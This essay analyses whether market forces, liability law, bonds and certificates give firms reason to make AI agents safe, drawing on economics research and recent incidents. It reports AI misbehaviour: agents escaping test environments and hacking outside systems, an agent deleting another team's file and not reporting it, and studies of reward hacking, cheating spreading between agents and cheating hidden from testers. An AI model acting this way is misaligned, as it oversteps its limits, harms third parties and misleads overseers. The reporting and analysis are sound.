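Tsoy assumes that safety work costs money but never makes an agent less useful, whereas the race argument depends on precautions slowing a firm down. His results therefore apply best to controls such as better test cases or a quick check on the refund amount, and least well to human approval, which keeps customers waiting.

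He also excludes catastrophic risks, as do Gordon and Loeb. The firm in their model treats a 1% chance of losing $100 million as no worse than a certain loss of $1 million, which is unrealistic if the larger loss would ruin it. A firm that wanted to avoid that risk would spend more on protection, though one that could escape part of the loss through bankruptcy might spend less.

The main version of Tsoy's model treats the firms as identical. He finds similar behaviour when their costs differ, although the formulas become harder to interpret. He also assumes that no firm gains enough of an advantage from the AI model to drive its rivals out of the market.

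A more serious problem is that customers may not notice an accident, or may blame the wrong company, and then the shop's reputation doesn't suffer. Someone who receives $30 instead of $35 may never check. If customers can't judge the quality of an agent, A overstates the shop's reward for making it safer. If the harm falls on an outsider, the shop may lose nothing.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. According to Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, they used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help take control of its systems. The theft is a useful test of the theory because Binance both deployed the tool and paid for the loss.

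Binance promised to cover its customers' losses in full. CNA published *Binance says it has covered 90% of losses from $6.3 billion hack* (2026) on 1 November. Altus (2026) reports in *Binance co-CEO says customers won't lose a dime after massive $6B heist* that, two days later, the company had drawn on dedicated reserve funds and replaced 98% of the assets.

Binance's reserve funds and an earlier case are better evidence that it expected to pay for thefts than a promise it made after one. *Binance Founder Zhao Denies Crypto Market Crash Accusations* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that Binance offered customers and businesses about $600 million after the cryptocurrency crash of October 2025, even though its founder denied that it was a key driver of the crash. A company that pays when its responsibility is in dispute could expect to pay when thieves steal from its own wallets. Since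 the reserves were Binance's own money rather than an insurer's, they gave it no reason to be careless.

Binance therefore had a strong incentive to prevent the theft, but it happened anyway. This is consistent with the theory, because even the best level of spending leaves some risk. If the chance of such a theft was 1% a year, the expected loss was $63 million a year, and Gordon and Loeb's limit would be about $23 million a year. If the chance was 5%, the limit would be about $116 million. To judge whether Binance spent too little, we would need to know its security budget and what it could reasonably have believed about the risk. The final loss may be smaller than $6.3 billion, since Constantin reports that about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted by 3 November.

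Binance had a warning in June, when it detected an infection on an engineer's computer. This should have raised its estimate of the risk, and so the amount worth spending. But the warning may have seemed more routine then than it does in hindsight. Constantin also reports that Binance counted 57 suspected threats linked to North Korea that it had stopped during the year.

Binance's incentives may also have been stronger for some kinds of safety than for others. In May, The Block's *Binance says AI security systems prevented $10.5 billion in user losses* (2026) reported on about two dozen AI features that protect customers from scams. Customers can see such features, and Binance can advertise them, but tighter restrictions on an internal tool would win few customers because customers can't see them. The promise to cover losses makes those restrictions even less likely to attract customers,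 because someone who expects full repayment has less reason to look for a safer exchange. Preventing a theft would still save Binance money, but those savings would have to justify the restrictions without added sales.

A company's interests can also differ from those of its staff. An engineering manager whose team works faster with a powerful AI tool benefits every day, while the owners bear most of a rare loss. Gordon and Loeb note that they did not model conflicts of this kind between senior managers and the head of security. The published accounts do not show that such a conflict contributed to this theft, but the possibility is a reason not to assume that a $6.3 billion loss to the company matters equally to everyone who sets its controls.

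The size of the theft also doesn't show how much Binance should have spent on securing the AI tool, even though the Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* presents the theft as a warning about AI tools in the workplace. A control on the tool is worth only the expected loss it prevents. If the thieves would have succeeded without the tool four times out of five, even a perfect control on it would have prevented only a fifth of the expected loss.

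Binance's payments also don't cover all the harm. The FBI attributes the theft to a North Korean group, though North Korea denies involvement. If the FBI is right, the money may pay for things that hurt people who were never Binance customers, and the company had no financial reason to consider that harm.

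## When outsiders bear the harm

Suppose the shop's refund agent treats every customer correctly but, ten times a year, gives a stranger the home address of someone who received a gift. Each leak costs the recipient $5,000 in new locks, lost working days and worry. An automatic check that would stop all ten leaks costs $20,000 a year. The check is worth having because it prevents $50,000 of harm, but the shop saves only the compensation it would otherwise pay. If one recipient in ten traces the leak to the shop and wins full compensation, the check saves the shop $5,000 a year, so the shop leaves it out. At least four in ten would have to win full compensation for the shop to recover the cost of the check.

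Economists call such harm an externality because it falls on someone outside the transaction that caused it. The gift's recipient never chose the shop and has no business to take elsewhere, and the shop's customers have little reason to object to leaks that don't harm them. A shop that buys the check anyway has higher costs than its rivals and no extra sales.

### Where market discipline weakens

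Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, sorts accidents by who suffers the harm and by its size and frequency. The two large accidents in this table are Trout's examples, and the two small ones are refund agent examples classified the same way.

| | Harm to customers | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | The refund agent pays a customer $30 instead of $35 | The refund agent gives a stranger a gift recipient's address |
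| Large (over $100 million) and rare | A coding agent puts a bug into a core technology platform, and systems shut down widely | A model still in testing copies itself to other servers and commits major cybercrimes before anyone stops it |

The market is best at preventing small, frequent harm to customers, because they can take their business elsewhere. Reputation can partly make up for what customers can't see, although Trout cites research in which it works less well as the number of competitors grows.

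Outsiders have no such influence, and their protection depends mainly on liability, the legal duty to pay for harm. Rivals can also copy the results of safety research, so the firm that paid for it gets only part of the benefit.

Market discipline is weaker for rare disasters, even when the victims are customers. If an accident happens once in fifty years, a manager who stays for three has about a 6% chance of being in charge when it does. A firm may also expect the government to rescue it or compensate the victims. Large accidents rarely harm only customers or only outsiders. If a coding agent causes a platform to fail, the failure hurts the company that bought the agent and the platform's users, who may never have heard of the agent's vendor.

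### A firm that cannot pay

Liability is supposed to make a firm treat other people's losses as its own, but a firm can't lose more than it has. Suppose an agent vendor is worth $50 million, including the future profits its owners expect, and its agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion in losses to outsiders. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the owners' expected loss is only $500,000. A containment system that halves the risk for $2 million a year would spare outsiders $5 million and the owners $250,000. The owners will turn it down even if they are certain a court would hold the vendor liable for all the losses. A vendor would have to be worth at least $400 million for the system to pay for itself.

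Such a firm is judgment-proof. Gordon and Loeb's limit on sensible security spending, about 37% of the expected loss, would be $3.7 million a year if the vendor had to bear the whole loss, but for this vendor's owners it is about $184,000. After the accident, victims would recover at most 5% of their losses, and probably less, because much of a start-up's value lies in its staff and software, which creditors can't easily sell.

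Having few assets can also encourage care, because if an accident bankrupts a firm, any money it saved by skimping on precautions goes to its victims. But as Trout notes, this hardly matters for rare disasters. At a 1% risk, the effect is like a discount of one cent on each dollar of precautions.

Financial trouble can make a firm take less care. In research that Trout reviews, a firm that is more likely to fail from poor profits than from an accident takes even less care than expected from its small assets, because cutting costs helps it survive. A firm whose main danger is an accident may take more care than is efficient. A young vendor running out of investors' money is closer to the first case.

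Trout also found that, on 2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay $20 billion in damages, roughly the most that commercial insurance could cover, but many start-ups probably could not. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, had earlier treated developers' inability to pay damages as the industry's main problem, but concluded that for the largest developers the race for market share probably matters more. Inability to pay is a more serious problem among the small companies that build agents on those developers' models, because they have far fewer assets.

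### What happened to Texas oil producers

A small oil company could once abandon a leaking well and go bankrupt. In 2001, Texas passed a law requiring oil and gas producers to post a bond, a financial guarantee that pays for environmental damage if the producer doesn't. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers based the bond's price on a company's ability to pay and its safety record, so a careless producer had to pay more or close.

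In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) measured the law's effects by comparing producers that already needed a bond with similar ones that didn't need one yet. This was possible because the rule began in March 2002, but each producer had to comply only when it renewed its annual licence, in a month that the state regulator had assigned.

Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* estimates that the share of firms leaving the industry rose by 5 to 7 percentage points, from a base of about 10%. Small firms made up nearly all of the increase. Among the smallest fifth of firms, 28% left in the first year of the rule, up from 17% the year before, while the share among the largest fifth stayed at 7%. Output from the smallest 80% of firms fell by about 5%, and most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records.

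Firms that left before the rule abandoned about 16 unplugged wells a month in total, and those that left afterwards abandoned about three. Violations of water protection rules fell by 25%. The rate of blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes uncontrolled, fell by 69% per active drilling rig, or by 51% when compared with Louisiana, which did not change its rules. The blowout figures are statewide, so they can't show which firms improved. But violations by large producers hardly changed, which fits the theory because those companies could already pay for the damage they caused.

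The law didn't solve the problem for good. The Pulitzer Center (2021) reports that bonds covered only a sixth of the state's cleanup costs in 2015. Mother Jones (2025) reports that Texas again has more than 10,000 wells with no known owner who could be made to clean them up. Plugging a well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*, and a producer can avoid the bill by selling the well. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that low-revenue wells are especially likely to pass to low-revenue firms, and that wells are less likely to be plugged after a transfer.

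A company could do much the same with a risky AI agent by running it through a subsidiary with few assets. A bond for agents would therefore have to cover the likely harm and stay with the agent when its owner changes. Someone would also have to be able to price it. Insurers could look up a driller's record, but they have little comparable data on AI agents.

### AI agents that left their tests

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems, according to Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs says in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that these systems belonged to other companies. A year earlier, Trout had given this kind of accident as a hypothetical example of large harm to outsiders, though the real incidents may not have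 been as harmful.

The developers ran the tests for their own purposes, while the companies whose systems the agents entered, and anyone whose data those companies held, bore the risk. None of them had to be the developers' customers. The developers' reputations could suffer, but no buyer had received a faulty product, so there was no one to ask for a refund.

Both developers could pay for a moderate loss, so bankruptcy is not the main obstacle to compensation. A victim first has to learn who broke in, and in a letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and other organisations complain that AI companies have not been fully open about such incidents with unreleased models. In the United States, a hacked company could then sue the developer for negligence, but it would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. That is hard without a settled standard for containing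 an AI agent. People whose data the hacked company held would have a weaker case, because US courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses.

Penalties for small incidents might still help prevent large ones. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) proposes that courts award punitive damages, on top of compensation, for near misses that point to a risk too large for anyone to pay for. The vendor worth $50 million would leave $950 million of a $1 billion loss unpaid. If a hundred near misses occur for every disaster, an extra $9.5 million for each near miss makes up the difference. At a 1% annual risk of disaster, the vendor could expect about one such award a year, which would give it a strong reason to contain its agent but also to hide near misses. The proposal therefore needs compulsory reporting to work, and it does nothing about disasters that come without warning.

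### Who is liable now

Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* describes a "liability wall" around American software. Vendors sell software as is, under contracts that disclaim liability. Courts have mostly applied strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, to physical products, and they have struggled to define reasonable care in writing software. But no general law protects software from lawsuits, and some suits have succeeded. Snap, for example, faced liability over a filter that displayed users' speed and led to car crashes.

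A contract between the shop and the vendor doesn't bind the gift's recipient, who can sue the shop, the vendor or the developer for negligence. In practice, as a reader of the essay points out, business users of software tend to bear the liability, because the developer can say it only supplied the tool. The shop therefore has the strongest legal reason to invest in safety, and the developer has the weakest. It may be better for the developer to have the strongest reason, since Trout reports growing agreement among scholars that developers can usually prevent AI accidents at the lowest cost.

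California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, relies on disclosure. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) note in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that the law caps penalties at $1 million, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The largest penalty is thus 0.1% of a $1 billion loss, too little to justify much safety work. The reports the law requires could be a stronger incentive, by showing victims, customers and insurers which developers have had accidents.

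In the European Union, the recipient of the gift has a clearer claim. Data protection law entitles people to compensation from a company that unlawfully discloses their data, so the shop has a direct reason to buy the address check. The revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. If a defective agent injures someone or damages their property, they can claim compensation from its maker without proving carelessness. This gives the vendor more reason to invest, but only individuals can claim, so the directive wouldn't help a hacked company.

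Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, notes that the EU never adopted a proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made some liability claims easier to prove. Tran also notes that a foreign developer's responsibility is unsettled when a local company builds a harmful chatbot on its model. Developers have less reason to prevent harm in countries where victims can't easily hold them liable.

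The EU's AI Act works through duties and fines instead of compensation. Its duties for high-risk systems include logging, human oversight and risk management. They apply to uses such as hiring and lending, so they wouldn't normally cover a refund agent. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). This gives the vendor of a hiring agent 16 more months to comply. A vendor that complied early keeps paying for controls that its rivals can still omit, and may be slower to prepare for the next deadline.

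The Act also covers developers of general-purpose models, whom the European Commission can fine up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, which could pay for a lot of containment. Reuters reports that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over the escapes as soon as December. But according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026), some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Act gives developers little reason to contain a model before release.

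### The bills before Congress

Congress is considering several AI proposals, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that deal with the most advanced models. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes the CLAIM Act, a separate proposal on liability.

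| Bill | Main provisions | How it would change a developer's reason to invest |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations evaluate models, with no binding federal safety standards | A bad evaluation could stop a release |
| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Enough safety to win approval becomes an entry requirement, with little reward for more |
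| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, binding standards, civil penalties and liability to third parties | A developer must meet the standard and may still save money by preventing further harm |
| CLAIM Act | Third parties can sue developers more easily | Harm to outsiders is more likely to cost the developer money |

The SAFE AI Act draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which closely matches the escapes. Suppose a containment system costs a developer $3 million a year and prevents $10 million of expected harm to outsiders. If victims must prove carelessness and therefore recover only a fifth of their losses, the system saves the developer $2 million in damages, which is less than it costs, so the developer has no financial reason to buy it. If victims need to prove only that the model caused the harm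 and therefore recover half, the system saves $5 million and is worth buying. Tsoy found that moving existing liability from shops to a developer changes nothing, because fees adjust. Liability to outsiders can have more effect because much of it would be new.

The draft has one Republican and two Democratic sponsors, but most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in March 2027, those measures would start in September 2028, so the bill would do little to change what a developer spends on an agent it launches next year. Congress could also choose a different balance. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that combined a duty of care for AI firms with an override of state AI laws. The duty of care would give firms a reason to invest in safety, but the override could remove stronger reasons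 that some states already provide.

### Small firms and useful agents

Liability and minimum standards may protect large companies from competition. A $2 million containment system would cost a vendor worth $50 million 4% of its value, but would cost a large developer a negligible share. A bond requirement can also exclude a careful firm, because the price of a bond covers the seller's own costs as well as the expected loss. The same argument arose almost immediately in Texas, where supporters of a bill to loosen the rules said that many small producers couldn't find bonds at a reasonable price, according to a 2003 analysis by the Texas House Research Organization.

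Part of a small firm's advantage may come from harm it doesn't pay for. The vendor in the earlier example imposes $10 million of expected harm a year and bears $500,000 of it, so outsiders in effect subsidise it by $9.5 million a year. Removing that subsidy will drive some small firms out of the market. In Texas, it drove out those with the worst environmental records, while most production continued under other owners. Basing the required cover on the harm a firm could cause would spare many of the rest. For example, a vendor whose agent can issue only small refunds and can't see addresses would need little cover.

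Hyperdimensional raises a broader worry, that lawsuits could bring the growth of American software "to a dramatic halt". Some slowdown is desirable, since liability should discourage uses of agents that do more harm than good. The production that disappeared in Texas was high-cost, and its harm to society may have exceeded its value. But a firm that pays for all the harm it causes and can't charge for all the good it does will also give up some worthwhile uses. Weil thinks developers and their customers already capture most of the benefits of more capable AI, while outsiders bear most of the risk. If he is right, liability is unlikely to discourage too much. The danger is greater if agents bring wide benefits that nobody pays for, as cheap software often has.

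Hyperdimensional's preferred alternative is to let AI systems negotiate contracts that divide the risk between developers and business customers and provide for compensating third parties. In return, developers would be shielded from ordinary lawsuits. This could work well for a shop, which can refuse bad terms. But as another reader of the essay objects, the central problem is what to do when a careless developer injures someone it has no contract with. An agreement made by other people would take away the gift recipient's right to sue the developer.

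## Whether buyers can tell a safe agent from an unsafe one

In the two-vendor game, buyers can see how much oversight saves them. If they can't, a vendor that spends 10 to save its buyers 12 earns nothing extra. Neither vendor invests, so their buyers keep bearing losses that would have cost less to prevent.

### Why good products leave the market

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) is the standard account of this problem. The owner of a used car knows from driving it whether it is good or a lemon (a bad car). Buyers can't tell, so both kinds sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, who keep them. Buyers then expect worse cars and offer less.

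Akerlof shows that this can destroy a market. Imagine cars whose value to their owners ranges evenly from nothing to $20,000, and which are all worth 50% more to a buyer. Every car ought to be sold. But at a price of $10,000, only people whose cars are worth less than that will sell. Those cars are worth $5,000 on average to their owners and $7,500 to buyers, who therefore refuse to pay $10,000. If the price drops to $7,500, the owners of the better cars stop selling, and the remaining cars are worth only $5,625 on average to buyers. At any price, the cars for sale are worth less to buyers than they would have to pay, so nobody buys one. Cars would sell only if they were worth at least twice as much to buyers as to their owners.

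*Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) uses the argument to explain why bad security products drive out good ones. Buyers can't judge how well a product will resist attack, so a vendor that spends more on protection can't charge more for it. A later paper by Anderson and Tyler Moore, quoted in TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007), adds that some evaluation schemes are so badly run that approved products are less secure than products chosen at random. Anderson also notes that managers often knowingly buy second-rate products from famous suppliers, because that choice is least likely to get them fired.

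The same thing could happen to refund agents. Suppose half of those on sale are safe, and a shop that knew which ones were safe would value and pay for each kind as follows.

| Per year | Safe agent | Unsafe agent |
|---|---|---|
| Value to a shop | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| Cost to the vendor | $32,000 | $15,000 |
| Vendor's profit at a price of $30,000 | −$2,000 | $15,000 |
| Vendor's profit at a price of $20,000 | −$12,000 | $5,000 |

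Shops that can't tell safe agents from unsafe ones offer the average value, $30,000. Vendors of safe agents lose $2,000 on each sale at that price, so they leave the market, and the price falls to $20,000. Yet a safe agent creates $8,000 more value than it costs, compared with $5,000 for an unsafe one.

If 60% of the agents were safe, the average value would be $32,000 and the safe vendors could barely afford to stay in the market. But a vendor, unlike the owner of a used car, can change what it sells. A safe vendor would save $17,000 a year by dropping its oversight. If it were one of a hundred equal vendors, the average value of an agent would fall by only $200, so it would keep nearly all of the saving, and every other vendor has the same incentive.

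How well this describes real agents depends on the fault. A shop can try an agent for a month, compare its refunds with what clerks would have paid, and cancel if it makes too many errors. A month will tell the shop little about a leak that happens ten times a year, and it may never find out about one. The vendor may not know about rare faults either, and Akerlof's argument requires sellers to know more than buyers. If neither knows which agents are good, vendors have no reason to withdraw the good ones, but nobody earns anything by making them better.

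### What a certificate has to do

A safe vendor would like to prove that its agent is safe, and economists call such proof a signal. A certificate can serve as a signal only if it costs unsafe vendors much more than safe ones. In the example, shops would pay $40,000 instead of $20,000 for an agent with a certificate they believed. A safe vendor would pay up to $8,000 for the certificate, which is its whole profit at the higher price, while an unsafe vendor would pay up to $20,000. The certificate therefore shows which vendor is safe only if it costs the safe one less than $8,000 and the unsafe one more than $20,000.

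A flat certificate fee can't separate safe vendors from unsafe ones. At $5,000, both kinds buy the certificate, so shops go back to offering a price based on the average vendor, and the safe vendors leave the market again. At $10,000, only the unsafe vendors buy it, and only for as long as shops mistake it for a sign of safety.

An unsafe vendor can't pass a strict examination until it builds the controls it lacks. Building them raises its costs by $17,000, but after those costs a certified safe agent earns $8,000 before the certification fee, compared with $5,000 for an uncertified unsafe agent. The unsafe vendor therefore does better by improving if the fee is below $3,000.

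Akerlof's first remedy, a guarantee, works without an examiner. Suppose a safe agent pays out $1,000 a year in wrong refunds and an unsafe one $21,000, and both vendors promise to repay these losses. Either agent is then worth $41,000 to a shop. After repaying the shop, the safe vendor keeps $8,000 and the unsafe one $5,000, so the safe agent is more profitable to sell even though shops can't tell the two apart. But the guarantee covers only losses that the shop notices, and it is worth little from a start-up that couldn't pay a large claim.

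Akerlof also mentions brand names and chains, which let customers punish bad quality by not coming back. *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene* (Jin and Leslie, 2009) found that this threat encourages restaurant chains to stay clean, but that franchised branches tend to free-ride on the chain's reputation. A small vendor that advertises the famous model inside its agent is in a similar position, since the model's developer bears part of the damage if the agent fails.

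### The privacy seals

In the 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier of online privacy. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, tested whether sites with seals were more trustworthy. For about half a million of the most popular websites, according to a large American internet provider, he compared the certifiers' membership lists with ratings from the company SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's software entered a new email address in each web form and counted the messages that arrived. On a separate virtual computer, it also installed the programs each site offered and scanned for spyware.

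| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

A seal should raise a user's trust only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, untrustworthy sites were 2.2 times as likely as trustworthy ones to have the TRUSTe seal. The association remained when he controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests. He disclosed that he was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

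He blames lax checking by TRUSTe, which relied mainly on sites' descriptions of their own practices and got its income from the sites it certified. It had revoked two certificates in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 led it to require a change at any site.

TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12% of applicants failed to earn its seal and that the rest all had to make changes first. Both claims are compatible with Edelman's result if untrustworthy sites were much keener to apply. A better defence is that the seal and the tests measured different things. TRUSTe's rules covered what a site disclosed about its use of personal data, and a site could follow them and still send its users hundreds of emails a week. But users took the seal as a general sign of good conduct, so it could mislead them even when it was accurate.

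Edelman suggests that sites could keep paying for a worthless seal because some users learn slowly or not at all, so later members benefit from the reputation of respectable early ones. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. The 5.4% in the table covers only members among the popular sites. Edelman judged all members by their recent behaviour, so the rise reflects which sites joined and left, and can't show whether individual sites got worse.

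BBBOnLine, run by the Better Business Bureau, examined applicants in more detail and required them to belong to a local branch. Three of its 287 member sites were bad, which looks better than average but could be chance. It had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog of applicants. It later stopped accepting new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined. A strict certifier can lose business to a lenient one if users treat their seals alike. The same could happen with certificates for AI agents, such as AIUC-1.

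### Grades in the restaurant window

A public authority can avoid this competition by grading everyone on the same scale. Los Angeles County inspectors had scored restaurants for years, but diners hadn't seen the results. In January 1998, after a television report showed filthy kitchens on hidden camera, the county began giving each restaurant a card with its hygiene grade. An A required a score of at least 90 out of 100.

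Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, followed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Before hygiene grade cards were introduced, a change in a restaurant's hygiene had no detectable effect on its revenue. Once restaurants had to display the cards, revenue rose by 5.7% for those with an A, or nearly $15,000 a year for an average restaurant. It rose by 0.7% for those with a B and fell by 1% for those with a C. Average hygiene scores rose by 5.3% after an adjustment for changes in the scoring rules.

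In cities that let restaurants choose whether to display the cards, scores still rose by 3.9%, though many of these restaurants may simply have been preparing for compulsory display. Theory also predicts something like this rise. In a lecture quoted in Athenarium's *Cars and lemons*, the economist David Autor explains that the lemons argument reverses when sellers can disclose their quality credibly and at little cost. The best sellers reveal their quality, buyers think less of those who don't, and the next best then have to reveal theirs.

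Jin and Leslie's best-known finding was that the cards cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%, but Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found no such effect when they compared Los Angeles with nearby counties that had not changed their grading. They first reproduced the 20% result, then extended the hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009. They found that a very large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California in the years before grading, and that illness then fell sharply across the region. The original method gave the same "effect" of grading for the nearby counties as for Los Angeles.

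In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their finding of a decline relative to the rest of California. They accepted that the decline was not statistically significant when compared with the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the cards might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Ho and colleagues had tested for such spillovers and found no significant evidence of them.

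For compulsory display in the original period, the new estimate is zero, with a 95% range from a fall of about 18% to a rise of about 22%, so the cards may still have prevented some illness. But the hospital figures had also been used to show that scores rose because kitchens were cleaner, not merely because inspectors had become more generous. Without those figures, the higher scores are weaker evidence of better hygiene. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. The revenue finding is more useful to agent vendors, because it shows that buyers can ignore quality for years and start paying for it within months of seeing a grade.

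The grades must also be reliable. *Fudging the Nudge*, a study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, found problems with grading in practice. In New York, for example, inspectors' standards varied so much that the grades meant little, according to earlier work that Ho and colleagues cite.

### A public score for AI models

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched something similar for AI, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It publishes the results of 17 safety benchmarks, one of which measures how often a model cheats when it works as an agent. Cheating, or reward hacking, means passing the check on a task without doing the task properly, or reaching the goal in a way the user would not accept. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte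 file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

The benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. Among the 20 models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest score, 0.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 18.6%. Faisal reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8%, and that OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven lowest-scoring models.

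The range among Google's models suggests that a developer's name is a poor substitute for testing the model. It also suggests that a low cheating rate may not be a moat for long, since one developer's models can have very different rates, though these three may also differ in size and purpose. If large buyers refused any model that cheated in more than 10% of runs, Neon would qualify and Hydrogen would not. A low rate would then become an entry requirement, and a developer would gain little by reducing its rate from 5% to 1%.

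The tracker is too new for anyone to have measured its effect on sales. Evidence from restaurants suggests that the effect will depend a lot on where buyers see the score. *Digitizing Disclosure* found that when the review site Yelp posted San Francisco's hygiene scores, purchase intentions fell by 12% at low-scoring restaurants relative to the others. A prominent warning reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%. A cheating score on the page where a company chooses its model would probably have more effect than the same score on Gray Swan's website.

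Even a score that every buyer saw would do little to protect anyone else. Anderson repeats the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might spend $100 to protect their own computers but not even $1 to stop attackers from using those computers against someone else.

### What the score leaves out

Gray Swan tests models, but the shop buys an agent that a vendor has built on one. A vendor might choose a model with a mediocre score and add strict permissions and a check on every refund. Its agent could be safer than a rival's that has a higher-scoring model but no checks. If buyers rely on these scores, vendors have a reason to pay for a higher-scoring model and little reason to pay for an oversight layer.

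The deployer's setup can also change how a model behaves. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks under different instructions. Strict warnings against cheating reduced the share of runs with cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four of the models cheated more when warned. A deployer's instructions could therefore make a model behave much better or worse than its public score indicates.

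Agents that work in teams may behave differently from those tested alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes experiments with about 20,000 agents, in which agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. When the teammate's cheat had succeeded, 94% cheated, and 34% did even when an AI reviewer had rejected it. A low cheating rate for a single agent is therefore weak evidence of how a vendor's product will behave when a dozen agents share their work.

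Tests can also miss rare failures. If an agent makes a disastrous mistake once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 500 runs has about a 5% chance of catching it, but a shop that uses the agent for 100,000 refunds a year should expect ten such mistakes. The score also counts every cheating run equally, whether the agent skipped a minor step or destroyed another team's work. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents and rates 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the complaints, and buyers can't turn them into a failure rate without knowing how many tasks went well.

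Testers can also miss cheating. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, treats the cheating rates in its own tests as lower bounds for this reason, and NIST, the US standards agency, warns against reading its figures as absolute claims about any model. If Gray Swan's method has the same weakness, a model that hides its cheating well would score better than one that hides it poorly.

Developers may also tune their models to the benchmark. In an article from Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2005), Leslie warned that health insurers graded on a report card might change their behaviour just to get the best grade. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. Developers can still train on similar scenarios, which is good if the model also becomes more honest at other work. Buyers could check this by testing the model on their own tasks, but those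 able to do so have less need of a public score.

Finally, the buyer has to trust the tester. AEF-1, a standard for independent AI evaluators, requires them to have a policy on conflicts of interest. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) objects that the standard's employment check overlooks recent jobs at a developer and pending job offers, and that evaluators may soften their findings to keep their access to future models. Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, discloses in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 38% of its 2025 revenue came from donations by employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, although it had done no paid evaluations. These donations don't show that Transluce's findings are biased, but a buyer who wants to rely on those findings has to decide how much the donations matter.

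## What the SOC 2 market shows

Companies that buy software often ask the seller for a SOC 2 report, in which an outside accountant describes the seller's controls over customer data and gives an opinion on them. The AICPA, the American accountants' institute, created the system in 2011 because buyers couldn't check those controls for themselves. Buyers of AI agents now have the same problem, and the SOC 2 market is the closest guide to what happens when buyers ask for a certificate.

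### How a company gets a SOC 2 report

Suppose the vendor of the refund agent stores names, addresses and orders for 500 shops. It can't let every shop send its own inspectors. Amazon's cloud business has this problem on a much larger scale, and as Schoenfeld explains in *Are Financial Statement Audits Too Coarse?* (2020), it hires the accounting firm Ernst & Young to do one audit for all its corporate customers. The refund vendor would take these steps:

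1. Its managers decide what the audit covers, which can be the whole company, one subsidiary, one business function or a single system.
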